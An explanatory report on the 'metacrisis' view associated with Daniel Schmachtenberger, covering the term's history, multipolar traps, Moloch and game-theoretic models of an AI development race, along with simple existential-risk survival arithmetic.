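# The Metacrisis View of AI: Multipolar Traps and Civilizational Design

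## What does "metacrisis" mean, and where did the idea come from?

"Metacrisis" is a name for the claim that many of the dangers facing the world, including climate change, nuclear war and uncontrolled artificial intelligence, share underlying causes. Proponents usually add that treating each danger separately will fail because these causes will keep producing new ones. The best-known proponent is Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher who has explained most of the idea in long recorded interviews.

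In Schmachtenberger's account, competition connects AI, war and ecological damage. If an AI company spends an extra year testing its model, a rival that skips the tests can reach the market first and take the customers. A government that gives up a new missile risks falling behind an adversary that keeps building. A country that stops burning cheap coal bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit of a cooler climate. The world can end up with unsafe AI, an arms race and a hotter planet even if none of these actors wants them. Schmachtenberger calls this a multipolar trap, a situation in which each of several independent actors does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Jonah Wilberg's overview *Metacrisis* illustrates the trap with AI companies and the climate, and Cooper's *Rise of the Emergentsia* (2019) applies the same idea to the military-industrial complex.

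Three terms come up often in this literature. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in it, such as factory smoke that neighbours breathe. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Schmachtenberger applies this idea to whole societies. According to Wilberg's *Metacrisis as a framework for AI governance*, he regards civilization itself as a system misaligned with core human values.

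"Attractor" comes from the mathematics of systems that change over time. It means a state that a system tends to move towards from many different starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. Schmachtenberger holds that the present world tends towards one of two attractors, cascading catastrophe or authoritarian control. He calls the stable alternative he hopes for the "third attractor".

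### Where the word came from

The idea of a metacrisis is older than the word. In 1970 the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with long-term global problems, described a "meta-system of problems" that nobody could solve piece by piece. Its more famous 1972 report, *The Limits to Growth*, traced the threat to exponential growth in population and resource use. Wilberg found only a few uses of "metacrisis" in academic databases before 2010, all narrow; one concerned political stalemates in the Middle East. A 2011 paper by Lane and van der Leeuw came much closer to the present meaning. They argued that the financial, energy and climate crises had a common origin in a "social meta-crisis", which they blamed on how society organises innovation.

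Around 2015 two groups took up the word, apparently independently. One was made up of scholars who wanted to combine integral theory with critical realism. Integral theory, developed by the American writer Ken Wilber, sorts the aspects of any subject by whether they are interior or exterior and whether they are individual or collective. On this view, a full account of climate change would have to cover private feelings and shared beliefs as well as bodies and institutions. Critical realism, founded by the philosopher Roy Bhaskar, looks for the underlying mechanisms that produce observable events. Scholars from the two schools met in Luxembourg in 2010 and at four later symposia, and they brought the word into print in their anthology, *Metatheory for the 21st Century*.

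The anthology's editors, Bhaskar, Nicholas Hedlund, Sean Esbjörn-Hargens and Mervyn Hartwig, defined metacrisis as a set of connected crises together with the ways people interpret and respond to them. In the passage, which P2P Foundation's *Meta-Crisis* reproduces, they conclude that technology alone cannot supply the answer and that nobody can even see the problem without metatheory, meaning theory about how to combine other theories. As editors of a book of metatheory, they had a stake in that conclusion. Nørgaard, Hedlund and Meglin (2025) continue this line of work in *Mapping an Ecology of Integrative Approaches to Addressing the Meta-Crisis*, where they use the word for the world's interrelated crises together with "their underlying network of root causes".

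The other group were post-liberal theologians, Christian thinkers who blame liberalism for the loss of community and shared purpose. Milbank and Pabst (2016), in *The Politics of Virtue*, described a "meta-crisis of liberalism". In their view, liberal thought treats people as separate individuals, so liberal societies chase wealth, power and pleasure until economies, communities and ecosystems break down. Robert Song, reviewing the book, explains that they see the left's liberalism of rights and the right's liberalism of markets as sharing a single core. As Spencer (2016) put it in *Post-liberal rocket fuel*, the trouble is therefore "with" liberalism and not merely "within" it. Williams (2016), in *Liberalism and capitalism have hollowed out society*, gave the school's most widely applicable definition, which involves neither AI nor game theory: a system in metacrisis goes from one crisis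 to the next without ever recognising the mechanisms that undermine it.

Jonathan Rowson, a chess grandmaster who co-founded the British charity Perspectiva, first met the word in Milbank and Pabst. His own use of it concerns meaning and perception. Rowson (2021), in *Tasting the Pickle*, described four patterns of metacrisis:

- a socio-emotional one, the lack of any global "we" able to act on global problems;
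- an epistemic one, ways of knowing that defeat their own purposes;
- an educational one, the gap between what people now need to learn and what they do learn;
- a spiritual one, a failure to imagine a different kind of world or to ask what life is for.

Rowson also warned there that trying to capture the metacrisis in a single definition is "a kind of trap". He later defined it in his essay *Prefixing the World* as a threat to truth, beauty and goodness that comes from a persistent misreading of reality, but added that the definition "might change".

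Schmachtenberger's version is structural and dates from about 2018. Its founding text is Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, which is barely a page long and which Cooper dates to June of that year. It states that all human-made catastrophic risks are symptoms of two underlying patterns, which Schmachtenberger calls "generator functions". One is win-lose competition combined with ever more powerful technology, and the other is a fragile built world that uses up the living systems it depends on. The text does not use the word "metacrisis". Wilberg attributes Schmachtenberger's later adoption of the word to his long interest in integral theory and his work with Zak Stein, a philosopher of education who had contributed to the 2015 anthology. Schmachtenberger added two ideas from the online "rationalist" community, where much early discussion of AI risk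 took place: the concept of existential risk, and the account of multipolar traps in the blogger Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch".

### Where the definitions conflict

Writers disagree about what "metacrisis" covers. The Consilience Project's *About the Project*, the nearest thing to an official statement of Schmachtenberger's usage, applies the word to the world's interconnected problems and to "the common underlying dynamics that give rise to them". Nørgaard and his co-authors also include both. But Second Renaissance's *Metacrisis* uses the word only for a crisis at the foundations of a civilization, in its core views and values, from which the visible crises follow. Climate change is therefore part of the metacrisis in the broader sense but only a symptom of it in the narrower one.

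Writers on the metacrisis disagree more deeply about its causes. Wilberg sorts these writers by whether they stress "inner" causes, in psychology and culture, or "outer" ones, in incentives and institutions. Stein mostly stresses inner causes. His 2022 article "Education is the Metacrisis" describes four linked crises, of meaning, sensemaking, capability and legitimacy, and places the most pressing problems "in our heads". ("Sensemaking" here means working out together what is true and what matters.) Nate Hagens, a former Wall Street financier who hosts the podcast The Great Simplification, stresses outer causes, as Schmachtenberger does, but his are physical. He argues that cheap fossil energy built an economy that behaves like a single "superorganism" and cannot keep up its consumption as fuel becomes costlier to extract. He too allows for inner causes, namely a human appetite for status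 and quick reward that evolved in very different conditions.

The disagreement between the two sides affects what people should do. Schmachtenberger accepts that culture and psychology matter but doubts that wisdom can spread while competition puts it at a disadvantage. In his view, an AI company that adopted a culture of restraint would lose ground to a faster, less scrupulous rival, so the incentives have to change too. Several authors reply that the incentives depend on culture. Stein, Wilber and Marc Gafni, writing together as David J. Temple, trace win-lose rivalry to a "global intimacy disorder", a habit of treating people and nature as mere instruments. Rufus Pollock and Rosie Bell blame modern beliefs in individualism, material progress and human separateness from nature.

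Whether to start with values or incentives depends largely on whether a group that changed its values first could survive among groups that had not. If it could, education and culture are a sensible place to begin. Otherwise, people who adopted the new values would keep losing positions of power, and Schmachtenberger's emphasis on incentives looks right. Both camps sometimes write as if they could settle this question by definition, but neither can.

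Writers also disagree about how many causes the metacrisis has. Temple's book proposes one root, Schmachtenberger's 2018 text names two, and Hedlund's thesis *Visionary Realism And The Emergence Of A Eudaimonistic Society* finds causes in all four of Wilber's categories. Wilberg, posting as JonahW in *Metacrisis Lineages*, explains that the number matters because reformers could focus on a single root cause, such as capitalism, but would need to address several interacting causes at the same time. This disagreement has fed complaints that the concept is too vague to use.

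### Metacrisis and polycrisis

A polycrisis is a set of crises that occur together and make one another worse. The French thinker Edgar Morin introduced the term with Anne-Brigitte Kern in their 1993 book *Terre-Patrie*. It stayed fairly obscure until the historian Adam Tooze popularised it in 2022. The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has since tried to make the term precise by asking how slow-building stresses and sudden triggers in one system, such as finance or food supply, push another into crisis. The usual example is the Covid-19 pandemic, a health emergency that became a financial and educational one within weeks.

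Researchers in the Cascade tradition hold that a polycrisis has no single underlying cause. Like metacrisis theorists, they want coordinated policy, because a measure that eases one crisis can aggravate another, but they expect to need many different strategies. Metacrisis theorists claim that the crises share underlying causes. If they are right, polycrisis researchers are studying symptoms, but otherwise there is no shared cause for metacrisis theorists to address. Evidence that crises interact cannot settle the disagreement, because both views predict such interactions.

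Rowson objects to "polycrisis" for a different reason. He thinks the word "fetishizes complexity" and leaves people watching a world spin out of control, with nothing to work on. That may be a fair complaint about the word's effect on morale, but it doesn't bear on whether the crises have a common cause.

The boundary between polycrisis and metacrisis is also less clear than either side suggests. *The social pathology of polycrisis*, a paper in the academic polycrisis literature, traces the entangled crises to an underlying belief system centred on an exaggerated sense of human exceptionalism. This is a metacrisis argument, though the paper uses the term polycrisis. Wilberg points out that a metacrisis with many interacting causes, inner and outer, begins to look like an ordinary polycrisis. Hedlund answers that the inner dimension still sets metacrisis apart. This answer is weaker than it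 looks, because a polycrisis researcher could also add beliefs and emotions to the model.

### People, organisations and sources

Schmachtenberger and Stein co-founded the two bodies that publish most of the written work. The Civilization Research Institute is an American nonprofit whose stated aims are to prevent civilizational risks and improve social coordination. Its publication, the Consilience Project, first covered the state of public sensemaking and now issues articles only occasionally. The project credits its articles to the organisation as a whole, to keep attention on the content and protect its writers, so readers cannot tell which arguments are Schmachtenberger's own. The institute's longer papers are written for readers who already know the theory. *Reality Check* (2025), an attack on the record of past efforts to improve the world, refers newcomers to explanations published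 elsewhere.

A looser network surrounds these bodies, which the writer Joe Lightfoot named the "liminal web" in 2021. It includes integral theorists, "metamodernists" who want to move beyond postmodern criticism without abandoning it, and Game B, a group that wants a cooperative successor to the present social order. Nørgaard and colleagues, who write as members, describe the network's communities as "para-academic" and concede that major research institutions have given them little attention. The network has also had little contact with the AI safety community. Wilberg found only a few comments and references on LessWrong, the main rationalist forum, even though both communities are interested in Alexander's essay.

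Most of the material is spoken. Schmachtenberger's conversation with the psychologist John Vervaeke and the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist has drawn more than 400,000 views on YouTube, and he recorded eight instalments with Hagens between 2022 and 2024. In an early example, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, he tells Rutt, a founder of Game B, that the many possible catastrophes "all are the result of some underlying common generator functions". The wording of these spoken arguments changes from one interview to the next, and they rarely come with references, so it is hard to identify a canonical version.

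Wilberg chose Schmachtenberger's account over its rivals for a comparison with AI governance because that account deals most deeply and explicitly with AI. For the same reason, this report uses "metacrisis" in Schmachtenberger's sense in the following sections and names the author when the word is used differently.

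## Why do its holders think many dangers have one cause?

Schmachtenberger's founding text asserts more than it argues, but his interviews supply most of the missing steps. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. People and groups play win-lose games, in which one side gets ahead at the expense of another side or of something shared, such as clean air.
2. These games do harm, and technology multiplies the harm that each player can do.
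3. The power of technology grows exponentially, and nobody can give it up, because a group that does so loses to its rivals.
4. The harm therefore grows until it exceeds what the world can absorb. (Steps 1 to 4 are the first "generator function".)
5. Meanwhile people build complicated systems, which cannot repair themselves, by using up complex living systems, which can.
6. The built world becomes more fragile and the living world loses its capacity to recover, until they collapse. (Steps 5 and 6 are the second generator function.)
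7. Every catastrophic risk of human making comes from these two patterns.
8. Any civilization that leaves them in place will therefore, in the words of Civilization Emerging, "inexorably self-terminate".

Step 7 is the claim that two serious problems explain all the others, and it has the least support of any step. Schmachtenberger told The Jim Rutt Show that he could prove that a small set of generator functions accounts for every such risk, but that the proof would take longer than they had. He named three generator functions in that conversation, while the published text has only two and gives no proof. The one missing from the text is that breaking things is easier than building them, which he linked to a tendency for solutions to narrow problems to cause larger problems elsewhere.

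### Rivalry multiplied by technology

Schmachtenberger says win-lose competition does harm directly, because each side tries to make the other lose, and indirectly, because each side takes from or pollutes whatever nobody owns. The indirect harm follows from how competitors measure success. A company counts profit and an army counts territory, and anything they don't count becomes an externality. In an interview for the podcast Future Thinkers, he puts armed drones and biological weapons in the same category as catapults and cannon, as more powerful means of doing what people have always done to one another.

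Animals also compete, but Schmachtenberger argues that lions have not eaten all the gazelles because the two species change at about the same speed. Faster lions catch the slower gazelles, the faster gazelles breed, and neither species pulls far ahead. By contrast, a fishing fleet can acquire mile-long drift nets within a few years, too quickly for fish to evolve a defence. Technology also makes power far more unequal among people than among any other animals. But an advantage over human rivals rarely lasts, because they copy whatever works, and both sides end up more dangerous with neither ahead.

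In *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023), Schmachtenberger uses the plough as an example of a technology that nobody can refuse. He describes a people who hunt buffalo but also revere them. To plough with a buffalo, they would have to castrate it, harness it and whip it along the rows. They refuse because they cannot reconcile their belief in the animal's spirit with treating it in a way they would not accept for themselves. A neighbouring people without this objection ploughs, harvests a surplus, grows in number and gets through bad years more easily. If the two groups come into conflict, the larger one wins. Soon everyone within reach is ploughing, because the other groups have either copied the winners or been replaced by them. Schmachtenberger calls such a technology "obligate".

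A Consilience Project article argues that ploughing helped to move religion away from animism and towards the idea that people should control nature, because it is hard to worship an animal that one has to beat all day. In its account, values and technologies shape each other, and neither determines the other. This makes the example bleaker, because the beliefs that might have restrained the technology disappear when the people who hold them disappear or lose their way of getting food.

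Schmachtenberger calls the story a thought experiment and says that events did not go exactly this way anywhere. It shows how adoption can become compulsory, but not how often it does. This happens only if the technology gives a large advantage and those who refuse it lack a comparable alternative and have to compete with the adopters. Without that competition, a group can refuse. The Amish, whom Schmachtenberger mentions as an extreme case of rejecting technology, have kept their way of life inside a state whose courts and army protect them.

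The story also doesn't show whether the compulsory technology does more harm than good, so step 4 could be wrong even if step 3 is entirely right. On The Jim Rutt Show, Schmachtenberger blames the plough for turning land into desert and driving species extinct, but those claims are separate from the one about refusal. An army that vaccinates its soldiers has an edge over one that doesn't, and the pressure to copy it saves lives.

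### Complicated systems and open loops

Schmachtenberger uses "complicated" for things that someone designs and assembles from outside, such as a laptop, a house or a water main. He uses "complex" for systems that organise and repair themselves, such as a forest or a human body. A laptop can't repair a cracked screen the way a body heals a cut finger. Designers also work towards a few goals and don't account for other effects. Schmachtenberger complains that his computer was hurting his eyes and posture because nobody had designed it with those in mind. He adds that it was made across six continents, so a failure in one place can halt production everywhere.

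Schmachtenberger defines toxicity as the depletion or accumulation caused by an open loop, which takes material from one place and leaves it in another. For example, nitrogen fertiliser that washes off a field collects in river deltas and creates dead zones in the sea. In a closed loop, material returns to where it came from, as when leaves in a forest fall, rot and feed the next generation of trees. He wants an economy that closes all its loops instead of one that deals with carbon dioxide, plastic and mercury one at a time.

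This is the more useful half of the theory for environmental questions, because it connects problems that people often treat separately. Burning oil depletes a reservoir and also adds carbon to the atmosphere, so a policy aimed at only one of these problems will miss the other. But the theory overstates the contrast with nature. Coal exists because ancient swamp plants died and did not fully rot, so natural systems also leave loops open, some for hundreds of millions of years. And although a burnt house cannot rebuild itself, a town with builders, insurers and taxpayers can rebuild its houses. Whether a town is complicated or complex depends on whether its people count as part of the system.

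Fragility alone therefore does not imply collapse. A built world that cannot repair itself will last as long as people repair it faster than it breaks and find substitutes for the resources it consumes before those run out. Schmachtenberger thinks they will eventually fail at this while growth continues, which may be true but does not follow from the definitions.

### Power without a theory of choice

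The founding text traces both patterns to a mismatch between "choice and causation". Science has given people a reliable account of what causes what, and so the power to change the world. They have no equally well-grounded guide to using that power. Ethics should provide one, but in its absence, the text says, "the default theory of choice has been game theory", meaning that people do what wins. Schmachtenberger told Future Thinkers that in practice whoever can pay for research decides what engineers build, and that the money comes from winning earlier rounds of the same competition.

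The astronomer Carl Sagan similarly said that humanity has grown powerful without becoming "commensurately wise". The philosopher David Thorstad quotes him in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) and finds the idea "thin on details". It leaves unclear what would count as becoming wise, why anyone should expect that to happen, and how much it would reduce the danger. The same questions apply to a "theory of choice".

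The plough example is also in tension with the claim that there is a cause deeper than rivalry. The people who revered the buffalo had a theory of choice. They knew what their new power was and was not for, but they still lost. Schmachtenberger therefore wants to change incentives as well as culture. He proposes "anti-rivalrous" arrangements, in which one person's gain adds to everyone else's. These address rivalry directly, so the supposedly deeper cause explains little that rivalry had not already explained.

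### Does an unreformed civilization have to end?

"Inexorably" is a claim about how risk adds up over time, which simple arithmetic can test. The chance of surviving a period is found by multiplying together the chances of surviving each year in it. If every year carries a 1% risk of a catastrophe that ends civilization, the chance of lasting a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 500 years it is under 1%. *Survival Strategies* (2008) points out that any constant risk, however small, drives the chance of surviving forever to zero.

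The 1% figure is only an illustration, and a high one. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, notes that the Stern Review, a British government study of climate economics, assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. Thorstad cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk this century, which is one in six, or about 0.18% a year if spread evenly.

What happens to the risk later matters even more than where it starts:

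| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 500 years | Chance of lasting indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0.7% | 0 |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 61% | 0 |
| 1 in 100, then 1 in 101, 1 in 102 and so on | 50% | 17% | 0 |
| Starts at 1% and halves every century | 37% | 14% | 13% |
| Starts at 1% and halves every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The last row assumes that the risk drops once every ten years. If it instead falls a little each year at the same overall pace, the chance of lasting indefinitely is about 86%.

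Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state the general rule in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If δ is the risk at each moment, the chance of surviving forever is e to the power of minus the total of δ over all future time. Survival is possible only if that total is finite, so the risk has to approach zero quickly enough. In the third row, the risk falls every year forever, but too slowly to prevent civilization from ending.

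So step 8 needs a premise that the founding text does not state: without the reforms that Schmachtenberger wants, risk will not fall fast enough. Exponential growth in technology does not establish that premise. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the risk of extinction depends on the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth raises the risk by the same small amount each year. In another version, the risk levels off at a ceiling. Both versions, like a constant risk, still end in extinction if nobody reduces the risk, and a steeper rise just makes that happen sooner.

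Even a well-reformed civilization would eventually die out, because some risk always remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural catastrophes threaten humanity with extinction at a rate below one in 870,000 a year. At that rate, humanity would have at least an even chance of lasting 600,000 years. "Inexorably self-terminate" therefore distinguishes unreformed civilizations only if it means that they end much sooner than that.

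In support of the missing premise, Civilization Emerging's *Existential Risk* states that the dangers are "not just increasing but accelerating". Carbon dioxide levels and computing power have certainly grown, but the probability of catastrophe need not rise with them. For example, two countries can double their arsenals while a hotline and better warning systems make war between them less likely.

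A stronger reason is that dangerous abilities spread. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a world in which a number of actors each have a small, fixed chance of ending civilization in any year. If civilization has a 50% chance of surviving 600 years when the number of actors is constant, it has the same chance of surviving only about 190 years when that number grows by 1% a year. This is Schmachtenberger's worry about "decentralized" technology in mathematical form. But the result depends on each actor's chance staying fixed, which leaves out any improvement in detection, defence or treatment that would make an attempt less likely to succeed.

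Schmachtenberger's own case rests mostly on the weakness of law. Rutt proposed a moderate alternative, a carbon tax of $50 a ton that rises to $200 over fifteen years, with a tariff on goods from countries that refuse to join. Schmachtenberger called the general strategy of regulating markets in this way "formally impossible". He argued that other countries would go on buying the untaxed goods, that voters would resent falling behind, and that the companies hurt by the tax would pay for its repeal. These are good reasons to expect a carbon tax to be difficult, but they fall well short of a formal proof that no such tax can last.

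Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the main argument on the other side. In their model, technology can make the world more dangerous, but a society can also give up some consumption for safety. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. They assume that β is larger than α, which means that restraint lowers risk by more than the same proportional advance in technology raises it. A society that held its consumption steady while its technology improved would therefore see its risk shrink towards zero. They argue that richer societies will choose something like this, because extra consumption matters less to the rich and they have more to lose. Risk then rises for a while and later falls. Their 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* adds that halting technological growth is not safe either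 once a dangerous technology exists, and that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero.

Others expect risk to fall for more practical reasons. *Duration of the time of perils*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces a list of such reasons by the researcher Carl Shulman, including local production that can recover from broken supply chains, settlements in space, and well-aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI.

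Thorstad doubts that any of this will happen soon enough. If new technology is why risk is high today, he argues, then the more powerful technology of the future should make it even higher. He was answering an earlier version of the economic model, in which consumption drove the risk, but one of his objections also applies to the later version. The optimistic result assumes that society spends the right amount on safety. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country would rather let the others pay for it, and together they will probably spend too little.

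Rivalry supports Schmachtenberger's argument most strongly here, because it gives a reason to expect that competing states and firms will reduce their risks more slowly than a single sensible planner would. How much more slowly is an empirical question, and the answer could put the world in either the third or the fourth row of the table. The optimists have not settled it either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their basic model, without policy, gives no reason to think that risk will fall. One can defensibly conclude that an unreformed civilization "could easily destroy itself", but not that it will do so "inexorably".

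### Common cause or contributing factor?

A factor can contribute to every danger on a list without being the best one to act on. Every house fire needs oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why some houses burn and others don't, and fire departments work on wiring, cigarettes and smoke alarms rather than removing oxygen from houses. To support Schmachtenberger's policy conclusion, it isn't enough that rivalry and open loops contribute to every danger. Removing them would have to prevent most of the dangers, and working on the dangers separately would have to fail.

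A long list of threats does not show that they share a cause. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers a civilization that faces several unrelated threats. It assumes that the share of civilizations that survive each threat is equally likely to be anything from none to all, which gives an average chance of one half. With ten such threats, the chance of surviving them all is one in 1,024. The outlook is grim even though the threats have no generator function in common. But in this model, eliminating a single threat doubles the chance of survival, so working on one problem at a time is effective.

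Schmachtenberger expects much less from such work. He told Future Thinkers that someone who tackles ocean dead zones or species loss as separate problems will delay collapse by a year at most, because collapse is "overdetermined", meaning that many other routes lead to it. That follows only if new threats appear about as fast as people remove old ones. The idea of a common cause matters to his argument mainly because it would explain why they do. Three cases suggest that the idea fits some dangers far better than others.

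The founding text covers only "human induced" risks. A pandemic that begins when a virus jumps from a wild animal to a farmer can partly fit that description, because human choices affect how bad the outbreak becomes. Clearing forests brings people closer to wild animals, aircraft carry the virus abroad, and a government may hide the first cases to protect its trade. The generator functions, rivalry and open loops, contribute to all of this. But viruses would still cross between species without them, and vaccines and disease surveillance would save lives even if both remained.

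An accidental nuclear launch is more closely connected to rivalry. Without hostile states there would be no missiles on alert, so rivalry is necessary for the accident. But it does not explain why a launch happens on a particular night, when a sensor gives a false alarm and an officer believes it, or why one arsenal is safer than another. Two pairs of equally hostile states could face very different risks if one pair stored its warheads apart from its missiles and the other kept them ready to fire within minutes. Ending the hostility would remove the danger altogether, but better procedures can remove much of it while the hostility lasts.

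The AI arms race fits the theory best. Developers hurry because they fear rivals, and new races can begin over the next technology, as the theory predicts. But rivalry explains only the haste, not the whole danger. A developer with no competitors and unlimited time could still build a system whose goals it had misunderstood, because nobody yet has a reliable method of alignment. Ending the race would only give researchers more time to find one.

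## What is a multipolar trap, and when can one be escaped?

A simple game shows why two AI developers might hurry even if neither wants to. Each chooses whether to test its next model carefully or rush it out, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for a developer, counting everything it cares about.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
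| Developer is careful | 3 (rival gets 3) | 0 (rival gets 4) |
| Developer rushes | 4 (rival gets 0) | 1 (rival gets 1) |

Rushing raises a developer's payoff from 3 to 4 if the rival is careful, and from 0 to 1 if the rival rushes. Rushing is better either way, so game theorists say it "dominates" care. Both developers rush and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by both being careful. Neither can do better by changing course alone, which makes this outcome a Nash equilibrium.

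This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a multipolar trap is the same problem with any number of players. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND that treats the race to artificial general intelligence as one. Rivalry creates a trap only if the lone rusher does best and the lone careful developer does worst. If an untested model brought its maker lawsuits instead of customers, the lone rusher might get 2 instead of 4, and a developer with a careful rival would have no reason to rush.

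### Three ways out

The simplest way out is a penalty. Suppose a regulator fines every developer that rushes 2. A lone rusher now gets 2 and two rushers get −1 each, so a developer does better by 1 if it is careful, whatever its rival does. Any fine above 1 makes care the better choice. If the regulator catches only one rusher in five, the fine has to be above 5 to average more than 1. The fine also has to apply to both developers. If only one faces it, that one is careful and gets 0 while its rival rushes and gets 4. Schmachtenberger's doubts about a carbon tax rest partly on this problem, since no government can tax the whole world.

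The threat of retaliation can keep developers careful without a regulator if they interact repeatedly. Suppose each developer is careful until the other rushes, and from then on always rushes. Each gives the next round a weight w compared with this one, which is below 1 if the developer is impatient or if there might not be a next round. Staying careful is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, or 3/(1 − w). Rushing earns 4 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + w/(1 − w). Care is at least as good as rushing if w is 1/3 or more. For example, care is worth 6 and rushing 5 when w is 1/2, but care is worth 4 and rushing about 4.3 when w is 1/4.

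One third is a low threshold. If w is the chance that the game continues after each round, the developers would play only one and a half rounds on average. But they can't retaliate until they notice cheating. If it takes five rounds to discover that a rival has been rushing, w has to be at least 0.8. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will encourage secrecy, which would make discovery slower. Retaliation also makes mutual care possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two developers who each expect the other to rush will still rush in every round.

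A winner-takes-all final round removes this way out. Suppose both developers know that the tenth model will settle the contest. In round ten there is no future to protect, so both rush. Since they will rush in round ten anyway, neither has a reason to hold back in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If nobody knows which round is the last, both can keep taking care as long as w, the weight on the future, stays high enough. A bigger prize makes that harder. If a lone rusher got 10 instead of 4, w would have to be at least 7/9, and a penalty for rushing would have to be above 7.

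A third way out is to make care more rewarding when both sides choose it. Suppose two careful developers can pool their safety research, which adds 2 to each one's payoff. Mutual care is now worth 5 to each, more than the 4 a lone rusher gets. A developer facing a careful rival now prefers care, but one facing a rusher still prefers to rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. With these numbers, a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful.

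In the stag hunt, each developer needs assurance that its rival will test carefully, so openness now helps. A developer that proves it is testing carefully gives its rival a reason to do the same, whereas in the original game that proof would give the rival a chance to take advantage.

Fear of a shared disaster can also change the payoffs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing the same risk of disaster. They can race indefinitely if the risk is low, but perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium if the risk is high enough. So whether AI developers are in a trap may depend partly on how dangerous they believe their work is.

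### Moloch and the fourteen examples

"Multipolar" was already an established word for a world with several great powers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used it for a future in which many advanced AI systems or their owners compete, rather than one with a single power in charge. That July, Alexander (2014) extended the idea to all of history in *Meditations on Moloch*. He took the name Moloch, an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice children, from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl".

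Alexander gives fourteen examples. In ten of them competition is so intense that anyone who holds on to some other value loses:

- the prisoner's dilemma;
- an auction in which people end up paying $10 for a $1 bill;
- fish farms that pollute the lake they share;
- rats that overpopulate an island;
- employers who can't raise wages without losing to cheaper rivals;
- families who need two incomes to buy a house near a good school;
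- farmers who displaced hunter-gatherers;
- arms races;
- cancer;
- governments that cut taxes and rules to attract business.

In the other four, competition is weaker and the result is waste instead of ruin. Students chase prestigious degrees, scientists stick to poor statistical methods, politicians hand out subsidies to companies, and members of Congress serve their own districts at the country's expense.

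The fish farms show how lopsided the incentives can become in a large group. A thousand farms would each earn $1,000 a month from one lake, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so nobody makes any profit. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm uses one, each makes $700. If one farmer then switches off the filter, that farmer makes $999 and the others make $699. Each filter saves the farms a total of $1,000 a month, but only $1 of that goes to the farmer who pays for it.

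Alexander thinks one principle unites his examples. Competitors for some goal get a chance to pull ahead by sacrificing another value. Those who take the chance prosper and the rest die out. Everyone ends up about where they were relative to their rivals, but worse off. He gives four reasons why the world isn't already ruined. There may be more resources than competitors can use. Cruelty may be inefficient, as when exhausted workers produce less. Companies and politicians have to please customers and voters. And people can coordinate, through laws, customs and institutions.

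Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three. Machines don't tire, and software that can copy itself could use up any surplus. A company whose robots do all the work no longer needs to attract workers. That leaves coordination, and his preferred form of it is a benevolent superintelligence that ends the competition.

### One trap or several?

The examples are hard to fit into one pattern. Nobody in the dollar auction is driven out of existence, and cancer cells don't choose anything. The auction may not be a problem of incentives, because bidders join without seeing where it leads, and someone who explains the rules in advance can keep them out.

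Wilberg (2025), in *Metacrisis and AI governance*, treats Moloch as a single system in which three different processes operate, and concludes that "there is no common dynamic". *Metacrisis as a framework for AI governance* defines the three processes. Perverse incentives reward behaviour that harms everyone in the long run. In a race, competitors must pursue a narrow measure of success or fall behind. Under evolutionary selection, those who fail to compete disappear, so harmful behaviour spreads.

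Each of these processes can produce careless companies. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's sales may skip safety tests even if the company has no rivals. Two companies may skip them because each fears the other. Or careful companies may go bankrupt until only careless ones are left, even though no manager has changed their mind. Changing the bonus would solve the first problem, and a binding agreement might solve the second. Persuasion and goodwill would do little about the third, because a company that became careful would be the next to fail.

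*Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats selection as central. It points out that the ordinary prisoner's dilemma does not match Alexander's principle, because the two prisoners play once, nobody dies out, and no process continues until things can get no worse. The rats, the underpaying employers and the cancer cells fit much better. The author Kristian Rönn similarly writes about "Darwinian traps" instead of multipolar ones to emphasise their origin in natural selection, as he explains in The Jim Rutt Show's *Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*.

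The post's model can use the payoffs from the two-developer game. In a large population, some developers are always careful and the others always rush. They meet in random pairs, and the type that earns more multiplies faster. If x is the careful share of the population, a careful developer earns 3x on average and a rusher earns 3x + 1. Rushers always earn 1 more, so the careful share changes at a rate of −x(1 − x). An entirely careful population stays that way until a rusher arrives, and then the careful share starts to fall. It takes as long to fall from 99% to 50% as from 50% to 1%.

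This is a clear statement of what Alexander seems to have feared, but the result depends on developers being paired at random. Being careful lowers a developer's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Care therefore spreads if careful developers are sufficiently more likely than chance to meet each other. With these numbers, the excess must be more than one third. Retaliation has the same threshold, because in both cases a developer needs to get back about a third of what it gives. Reputations, audits and the freedom to choose partners can bring careful developers together.

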